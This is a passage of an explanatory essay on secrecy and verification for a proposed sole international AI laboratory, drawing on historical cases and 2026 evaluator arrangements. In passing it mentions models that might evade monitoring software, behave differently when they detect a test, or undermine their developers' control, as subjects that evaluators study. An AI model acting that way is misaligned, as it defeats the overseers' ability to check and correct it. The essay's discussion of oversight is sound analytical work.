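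The orders were also much easier to impose than to lift. Any one of four agencies could make an invention secret, but all four had to agree to release it. One official observed in 1945 that reviewers were naturally cautious and left the orders in place. Gross found only 311 individual releases among 4,837 orders in the records of one agency.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, studied scientists who kept working but could no longer read the best foreign research. Before 1914, a leading German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but by 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists from the Allied countries then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues until 1926.

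Iaria and colleagues combined a 1914 census of university scientists with papers from 160 leading journals. After World War I began, the share of citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85 percent. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers showed no such fall, so most scientists had probably not seen the newer work, rather than seen it and refused to cite it.

The economists compared fields that had relied on leading research from the enemy side, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on research from home, such as American biology. After 1914, American biochemists published about 30 percent fewer papers a year in top journals, relative to American biologists. Scientists in the fields that had relied on enemy research also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations. The results held when the economists left out chemists, who did most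 of the weapons research, and when they adjusted for war deaths.

The very best papers mattered most. Scientists who had depended on the top 1 percent of foreign research lost at least twice as much output as those who had depended on the top 3 percent. The most productive scientists also lost far more output than the others.

### How far the wartime evidence applies to AI

Both studies measure how much research people produced, not how much of it was wrong, so they can't show whether secrecy would leave more errors in the laboratory's work.

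The sole laboratory would also be less isolated than a biochemist in 1917, because it could read everything outsiders published. Secrecy would mostly hurt outsiders. It would slow their capability research, as intended, but also their work on safety, medicine and small lawful models. The finding about the top 1 percent suggests that withholding even a few leading papers could cause much of this harm. The laboratory would then have fewer good outside papers to read.

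The wartime contractors are the most encouraging case for a secret laboratory, since Gross found no detectable loss of later citations to their inventions. Contractors could ask permission to discuss a secret invention with other trusted firms, and they had the government as a customer. It is hard to tell which of these helped. If permission to talk did, then a large group of cleared people can build on each other's secrets, and dividing the laboratory into compartments might harm its science more than keeping the public out.

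Gross's results are less reassuring about a long ban. Most of the orders lasted less than five years, and he warns that longer ones could have had very different effects. Scher and colleagues cite the 1951 law that made invention secrecy permanent as a precedent for restricting AI research. Unlike the wartime law, it requires officials to renew each order every year and lets inventors appeal. But the technical areas with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war, so heavy secrecy may have done little harm to invention as a whole, though Gross had no clean comparison group to settle this.

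### Can cleared reviewers replace open review?

Defenders of secrecy can reply that research needs good critics but doesn't have to be public to get them. The laboratory could give outside experts security clearances and show them everything. The American government tried this with a cipher in 1993.

In April that year the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. The chip used a cipher called Skipjack, which the NSA had designed and classified. To reassure the public, the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it in secret. They reported in July that there was no significant risk of anyone finding a shortcut for breaking Skipjack, and that its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret.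 They had little time and relied partly on the NSA's own tests.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the system around the cipher. At the start of each conversation, a chip sent a block of data from which the government could recover that conversation's key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything unless the block passed a 16-bit check, which had only 65,536 possible values. Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks on their own device until one passed. This took about 42 minutes on average with the prototype hardware, which was too slow for most phone calls but practical for email. The other person's device would accept the fake block, and the government could not recover the key.

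The panel was right about Skipjack. Soon after the government declassified the cipher in 1998, Biham, Shamir and a colleague found a shortcut against a version with 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling, but nobody has published one against the full cipher. But the panel's report covered only the cipher, and the flaw was elsewhere. Cleared reviewers usually answer the question their hosts ask. An AI laboratory might ask a panel whether a model passes its safety tests, but never ask whether the model could evade its monitoring software. Outsiders choose their own questions, although Blaze also needed access to the hardware.

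A second institution can catch some of the errors in secret research. The United States founded a nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The country has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, so the two laboratories check each other's assessments of the weapons, using their own experts and computer programs. Their rivalry was useful even when testing was possible. In the mid-1980s Livermore was reporting progress on an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Physicists at Los Alamos, who had the necessary clearances and expertise but did not answer to Livermore, argued that faulty detectors had produced part of the signal.

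If a sole AI laboratory had two rival divisions, like the ATLAS and CMS teams at CERN, they would need separate directors, budgets and staff. Having the second division test the first one's finished models would be fairly cheap. Having it train its own model from scratch would roughly double the computing bill, but only that would show whether a safety method works in general or succeeded once by luck. The divisions would also have to be free to expose each other's mistakes, which is difficult if one director-general answers for both.

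*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a system of closed review for a US government project. A board of technical experts would have legal power to approve or block the training of new models. One team would estimate the risk of catastrophe, and another would be responsible for reducing it. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could complain through a channel where complaints had to be resolved, and someone else would present the complaint to keep them anonymous.

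With these powers, the board could do more than the Skipjack panel, which could only give an opinion. But it would rely on the project's own tests and reports. Brundage suggests that an agency such as the NSA could supply some outside testing by regularly attacking a project's defences.

### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, researchers can keep a method secret and still let everyone check the result. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. The results came from an internal model that the company has not released. *OpenAI's Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The company also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and some statistics on the problems it had attempted.

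OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and that the other two depended on it. Mistakes spread this way whenever researchers build on earlier work. In a secret archive, where fewer people read each paper, a mistake could affect many more results before anyone noticed.

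About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean confirms that each small logical step in a proof follows from the rules. The check is the same whether a professor or a secret model wrote the proof, and readers don't need to know how the author thought of it. They can run the check on their own computers without training anything, so a ban on large training runs would not stop them.

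Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates the cryptographer Matthew Green's warning that people still have to confirm what a checked theorem means. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than two. The post gives a Lean version that looks correct but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement but reject any proof of it. A misstatement that happened to be true would be more dangerous, because Lean would accept its proof.

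In about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

Checking can also take a lot of work. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was 13 million lines long, and the blog's author ran out of memory trying to check it until Anthropic lent a machine with 500 gigabytes. The statement of another huge theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked all the difficult ones. A sole laboratory that published proofs like these should therefore also publish the definitions in a readable form and lend outsiders enough computing power to run the check.

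Most safety claims can't be checked this way because nobody can write them down precisely enough. The claim "This model will not deceive its users" depends on what counts as deception, who the users are and what they might ask. Even if the laboratory found a good definition, its evidence would usually be a set of tests, not a proof. If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent tests, a standard statistical rule gives 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. That still allows up to about 300,000 failures in a billion conversations. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test.

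Outsiders who doubted those results would need access to the model to repeat them. Proofs about simpler parts of the system, such as the limits on its network access, would not show what the model would try to do.

### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

A valid proof also doesn't show who deserves credit for it. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related problems. They had used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and put their drafts into Codex throughout.

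*On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes both sides, who agree on some of the timing. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI heard rumours on 1 September that two of the prize problems had been solved, and set its agents to work on all the open ones. The agents solved Navier–Stokes on 5 September, after about 88 hours. Another model took a further 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

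Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but he says he got no answer when he asked again about training. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies its result had any ties to the other research. OpenAI had offered to wait for Buckmaster to publish, or to let him write the paper on its result, but would not include Alpöge because he worked for a competitor.

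Anyone can check the proof, but only OpenAI holds the training records and logs that might show where its ideas came from. A sole laboratory would face the same suspicion if it let outside scientists use its models, because their questions and drafts would contain unpublished ideas. It could keep dated, tamper-proof logs and let an independent investigator search them after a complaint. Without such a system, scientists might avoid the laboratory with the best tools.

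Mathematicians' complaints went beyond this one case. On 11 September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter criticising AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding (Voss, 2026, *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*). When OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts the next month, mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). OpenAI has promised to fund workshops to help people understand the major results.

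In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, the mathematician Dimitris Koukoulopoulos (2026) proposes a public alternative to AI companies, perhaps built by the European Union and Canada. All researchers would have free basic access to leading models and could apply for more computing for large projects. The institution would guarantee that unpublished work never reached a system that might reproduce it. Koukoulopoulos also worries about young scientists. Julia Stadlmann spent two years on a result that improved a record about gaps between prime numbers for the first time in over a decade, and AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days.

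Despite the name, this is almost the opposite of a sole laboratory. Koukoulopoulos objects to a two-tier system in which people chosen by AI companies have research tools that nobody else can get at any price. A public institution would give everyone else an independent alternative. A sole laboratory would remove the alternatives, so its access rules would determine which scientists could work at the frontier. If it kept its models for its own staff, it would create the same two-tier system, run by governments instead of companies.

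### Would enough people check the alignment?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, argued against secrecy on safety grounds in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He was concerned that a company might build AGI and keep it from the public, leaving only the few experts with access to judge whether it was aligned. Those experts would be working under pressure inside one organisation, while most of the world's experts studied weaker systems and did not know what to worry about.

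A flaw is more likely to be found when more experts examine the work. As a rough calculation, if each expert independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing a particular flaw, twenty experts would have a 64 percent chance of finding it (1 − 0.95²⁰), and 200 would almost certainly find it. If the twenty share the same training and assumptions, their chance is lower than this figure suggests.

The best reply is that reviewers' access matters as much as their number. If outsiders can only read papers, each might have a 0.5 percent chance of noticing the flaw, and 200 of them would do no better than the twenty insiders. A sole laboratory could also employ far more safety researchers than any one company. Brundage points out that the best safety engineer can now help only one project, which may not be the one with the most capable models. And if the treaty worked, the laboratory's staff would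 not have to rush to beat a rival. Publishing everything could also help a covert project that had no safety experts.

This addresses much of Kokotajlo's concern about numbers, but less of the concern about independence. A researcher who thinks a company is being reckless can now resign and do similar work at a competitor. Someone who left the sole laboratory could not lawfully work on such models anywhere else, and MAGIC's non-compete clauses would rule out much of the remaining work. Staff would therefore have a strong reason to avoid offending their managers, even with an anonymous channel for complaints.

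The laboratory could reduce this problem by recruiting many reviewers from universities for fixed terms and letting them keep their old jobs. It could also publish what outsiders need in order to help, such as its safety arguments and the results of failed tests. With the same made-up figures, the twenty insiders and 200 outside readers would together find the flaw 87 percent of the time if they judged independently.

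## Does secrecy cost the laboratory its member states' trust?

Scientists would judge the laboratory by whether its results are right, while governments would also care who else has them. If the laboratory published nothing, different people would worry depending on whether it shared everything with all its members or hid some results from some of them.

### Suspicion from outside and from within

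Outsiders can notice a secret project without learning what it has found. In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for reactions to his work on fission, and saw that the leading American and British physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. Brundage suggests that a joint project's AI could look for scientists who stop publishing, as a sign of a rogue programme. Governments outside the treaty could watch the sole laboratory's staff in the same way.

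Governments outside the laboratory would mainly fear a bid for dominance. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that a country losing an AI race has a strong reason to attack before its rival gains a permanent military advantage. A government outside the sole laboratory would be well behind from the start and, if the research were secret, could not tell whether the laboratory was six months or ten years from such an advantage.

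Forethought tries to make staying outside the project tolerable. Countries that agree to stop training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's models, a shared 10 percent of its equity, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They could confirm that they had received their dividends, but to check the promise they would need to know what the models could do and who was using them.

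Members would worry that others were secretly getting better models. Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory because two rivals who promised to share their best models could each build a better one in secret and hand over an inferior version. A joint laboratory that stayed ahead of everyone would remove this fear, but only if both sides could see everything it did. Otherwise the host's staff could pass a stronger model to their own government. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would have half the data centres and most of the votes, so the other founders would have good reason to wonder whether this was happening.

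Hausenloy and colleagues suggest putting MAGIC in a neutral country, such as Singapore, because it has strong relations with both the United States and China. That would ease fears about the host country, but the largest funder's citizens might still fill most of the senior posts. Brundage wants government agencies to help protect the project, but warns that their involvement could make it look as if one country's security services had taken control of it. He also worries that a member with a secret project could use its vote to slow the joint one while it caught up.

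### Britain and the American bomb

Britain had a good claim to American atomic secrets. Its scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and in 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt agreed at Quebec to pool their countries' work. A year later they agreed to keep doing so after the war. They told Congress about neither agreement, so it did not know that the Atomic Energy Act it passed in August 1946 broke both. Senator Brien McMahon, who sponsored the Act, later said there would have been no such Act if he had seen the Quebec agreement.

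In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

It is hard to blame the Act for this, because ministers had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, eight months before Congress voted. They also feared that the Soviet Union might build a bomb and that the United States might withdraw from Europe, as it had after the First World War. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the British programme, thought the decision came from an almost instinctive feeling that a great power must have every major new weapon. Britain would probably have built a bomb anyway, though American secrecy made the work slower and more expensive and gave ministers another argument for it.

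The quarrel lasted twelve years. Talks about fuller sharing collapsed after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs in early 1950, because Congress would not send secrets to a country that had given a Soviet spy security clearance. The United States resumed extensive sharing only in 1958, after Britain had exploded a hydrogen bomb that the Americans had refused to help it build. A member that the sole laboratory shut out of its best results might conclude from Britain's success that it could regain access by developing the technology itself, and start a covert programme.

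### Britain and Galileo

Galileo is the European Union's satellite navigation system. Anyone can use its ordinary signals, but it also has an encrypted signal for governments, which is harder to jam or fake. After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, the European Commission decided to treat it as an outside country under security rules that Britain had helped to write. Britain could negotiate to use the encrypted signal, but its companies could no longer build the secure parts and its government would not fully know how they worked.

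In November 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May said British forces could not depend on a system Britain could not be sure of, and gave up the encrypted signal. Britain had by then contributed about £1.2 billion. It set aside £92 million to plan its own system, but dropped the idea in 2020. The system would have cost an estimated £3 billion to £5 billion.

Britain had already chosen to leave the EU, so secrecy didn't cause this break. The case still shows that a government may refuse to rely on something it can use but cannot inspect. Many of the laboratory's members could be in that position, able to use the models remotely but knowing little about how the staff had made them. Galileo's ordinary signals still work on British phones, much as CERN's papers are still free to read in Moscow.

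### Secrets that members want kept

Members would also have their own secrets, and would trust the laboratory less if it revealed them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, depends on confidentiality for this reason. More than 180 states give it inventories of their nuclear material and details of how their plants work. The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on the job. If a design is especially sensitive, a state can ask inspectors to study it on the state's own premises, so the agency never holds a copy. The agency publishes its overall conclusions but keeps most of the evidence confidential.

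This system has kept working despite some distrust. Iran has accused the agency of leaking the names of its scientists, and confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours. States still submit their data, partly because refusing would make them look guilty.

A sole laboratory would need similar rules for whatever its members told it about their chips, data centres and weak points. But the IAEA's example supports secrecy only for states' own information. The agency does not develop a powerful technology and then decide which members may learn about it, so its example is little evidence of whether members would accept secrecy about the laboratory's own discoveries.

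Urenco, the centrifuge partnership of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, jointly owned valuable secrets and lost some of the most important ones. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined an Amsterdam engineering firm that was a contractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the Almelo plant helping to translate German designs for an advanced centrifuge. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copies of designs and a list of suppliers, and helped to build the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

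The Treaty of Almelo set common rules on secrecy, but a German design still leaked because of lax security at a contractor in the Netherlands. The partnership continued, so one serious leak need not end an alliance, at least when the partners have a profitable business to protect.

### How the risk grows with each member

Security staff would want to limit access to a secret because each additional member with access raises the chance of a leak. If each member has a 2 percent chance of leaking the secret in any year, and the members' leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 1 − 0.98^*N* for *N* members.

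| Members with access | Within one year | Within five years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 64% |
| 9 | 17% | 60% | 84% |
| 30 | 45% | 95% | 99.8% |
| 100 | 87% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 2 percent yearly leak risk for each member is an invented figure. Real rates would vary between countries, and the thirtieth member to get access would probably guard the secret less well than the first. For thirty members to be as safe as five, each would have to cut its yearly risk to about a third of 1 percent. Even five members, at 2 percent each, would probably leak a secret within ten years, so members-only release works best for results that need protecting for only a year or two.

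The calculation also leaves out the danger of excluding members. Suppose each member denied access has a 1 percent chance per year of starting a covert project because it no longer trusts the laboratory. Limiting a secret to five of thirty members cuts the yearly chance of a leak from 45 to 10 percent, but creates a 22 percent chance that at least one of the other 25 starts a project. Whether that is a good trade depends on the secret, because a covert project would usually be worse than the leak of one training method, though perhaps not than the theft of the best model. Nobody has good estimates of how often members would leak secrets or start covert projects.

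### Dividing the secrets

Brundage proposes dividing algorithmic insights among teams, so that the damage from a leak would depend less on how many people have access. One team might know the new methods for pre-training, another the methods for reinforcement learning, and a third how to run the finished model efficiently. A defector could reveal only their own team's methods, which would limit what Brundage calls the "blast radius" of a leak.

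The laboratory could do the same with countries. If thirty members formed six groups of five, and each group saw a different sixth of the methods, the yearly chance of at least one leak would still be 45 percent. But the yearly chance of any particular method leaking would fall to 10 percent, and the chance of all six groups' methods leaking in the same year would be less than one in a million.

However, each member would not know five sixths of the laboratory's methods. Some people would have to assemble the parts into a working model, and the members would ask whose citizens they were. Brundage worries that outsiders might become unable to trust the project if too few people knew enough to vouch for all of it. He would therefore only pilot the division at first. If it did too much damage, the project could drop it and rely on having far more computing power than anyone else.

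The laboratory might be able to avoid part of this loss of trust. Brundage wants clear rules about who can know things and who can change a model's behaviour, and the laboratory could treat these separately. A member doesn't need the details of a training method if it knows who may alter the model's goals, how many people must approve a change, and when the goals were last changed. The laboratory could give all its members that information without helping anybody to build a model.

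### Evaluators who see what members cannot

A laboratory can also let a few trusted outsiders look at everything and report to everyone else. AI companies began trying such embedded evaluators on a larger scale in autumn 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic has therefore given a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, access similar to an employee's.

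*Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look Under the Hood* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report and can require cuts only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

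In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes limited access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes more of the conditions on Apollo's access. The table compares three of the arrangements.

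| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| What they study | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
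| Other limits on publication | Must not reveal the removed material | Needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What they may say about the limits | Whether a cut was justified | How cuts affect the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI refused |

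The main complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) was the assessors' limited access to staff. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

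The limit on Transluce would be the most damaging one for a sole laboratory, because members would care most about its unreleased models and a report that left those out would not reassure them. Transluce will at least give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A council of member states could receive unredacted reports in the same way, but every government on it would then have a copy.

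### What an evaluator's report can settle

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and shows how much a reader can learn from a redacted report. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, a broader right than the one it announced in October, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe where the cuts mattered.

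*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before late 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. The team also compared the company's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean well short of double.

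An evaluator could do the same for a member state that suspected the laboratory of playing down its progress. But the member could not check the evaluator's estimate. METR acknowledged that the cuts left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but defended them because the missing details could show other companies how to go faster.

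The subject of the assessment may affect how much a company needs to hide. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR examined the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' intentions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from cases it points out, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. Evidence that a model misbehaves probably helps a competitor less than evidence about how to speed up research. If that holds for the sole laboratory, evaluators could reassure members fairly openly about safety, but would struggle to do the same about how close the laboratory was to a decisive advance, which a suspicious government would care about at least as much.

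Members would also have to trust the evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and only authority that Anthropic can revoke. A bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and the sole laboratory's treaty could give evaluators the same protection by letting the members appoint them and denying the director any power to remove them. The laboratory could still ignore their reports. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the findings don't affect development decisions.

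Evaluators can also be a source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public AI models in March, and in May had tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. If thirty members each sent their own evaluators, thirty more organisations could leak the laboratory's secrets. A small team that all the members had approved would be safer, but a member that distrusted the others might also distrust a team they had chosen together.

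### Staff who can speak up

Employees can know things that nobody thinks to show an evaluator. Frits Veerman, a photographer on the joint project who shared an office with Khan in Amsterdam, noticed the theft while it was happening. He saw centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and told his superiors, but they did not act, and he had no way to tell the British or the Germans. He later lost his job. The Dutch authorities had their own suspicions by 1975, but Khan still left the country freely.

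Every scientist at a sole laboratory should be able to report concerns to an office that answers to all the members, without permission from a manager or their own government. MAGIC's prison penalty for disclosing secrets would need an exception for such reports, and every member would have to write it into its own law. Otherwise a scientist who lawfully made a report in Geneva could be arrested on returning home.

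Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a lower bar for protecting whistleblowers in an American project. American law for contractors already protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger". The proposal would also cover anyone who reasonably believed that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The lower bar matters for AI because a researcher may have good reason to worry about a model without being able to say what it will do.

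Urgent reports also need a fast route. In 1959 the United States set up a system called CRITIC to carry the most urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year it cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. By 1979 any official could write a message, but only the NSA could send it on. A sole laboratory could build a similarly fast system that sends each alert to every member at once. It should not route alerts through a single office, because the host's officials could then hold back a warning about the host.

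Members could learn from a credible complaint that the laboratory's leaders had lied, and perhaps where to look for evidence. An absence of complaints would be much weaker evidence that the leaders were honest, because staff might be loyal or afraid, or might work in compartments too small for them to notice anything wrong. A government could also plant a false complaint to slow the laboratory down, so investigators would need to see the evidence before telling members whether a complaint was true.

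### Proof without disclosure

Arms-control researchers have looked for ways to confirm a fact without trusting a person. An inspector who checks a warhead before its owner dismantles it needs to know that the warhead is real. But a detailed measurement would reveal the design, which the owner would never allow.

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids this. The owner shines neutrons through the warhead onto a set of detectors, which count the ones that get through. Before the test, the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count. For example, the owner loads 700 where a real warhead would add 300, and 550 where it would add 450. A real warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, so the inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake would bring some detectors to a different total.

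The owner could try to cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector picks a reference warhead, such as one from a missile in service, and the owner prepares two supposedly identical sets of detectors. The inspector then decides at random which set to use on the reference warhead and which on the warhead being checked. If the owner has prepared the sets differently, the test will detect it at least half the time. After ten rounds, the chance of cheating undetected is less than one in a thousand.

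Researchers at Princeton tested the idea in 2016 with blocks of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. The detectors showed when someone had rearranged the blocks, but revealed nothing about the arrangement when it matched the reference. The experiment showed that the physics works, but not that two hostile governments would accept the equipment or agree on which warhead to use as the reference.

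In AI, zero-knowledge proofs could work similarly, using mathematics instead of neutrons. The laboratory would register a digital fingerprint of each model's weights. When a member used a model remotely, a proof would confirm that the answers came from weights with the registered fingerprint. The laboratory then could not secretly switch a member to an inferior model, which is one form of Goldstein and Salib's problem. A proof could also confirm that a registered model had passed a particular test, if the technique became fast enough for very large models.

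A proof about a registered model can't show that the host has no better model that it never registered, just as the warhead method can't show that a country has no other warheads hidden in a tunnel. Members would have to look for evidence of an unregistered model in the hardware. If they knew how many chips the laboratory owned and how much computing each registered training run had used, they could check whether enough computing was unaccounted for to train another model. The laboratory could publish those totals without describing any of its methods, but inspectors would still have to enter the data centres to count the chips.
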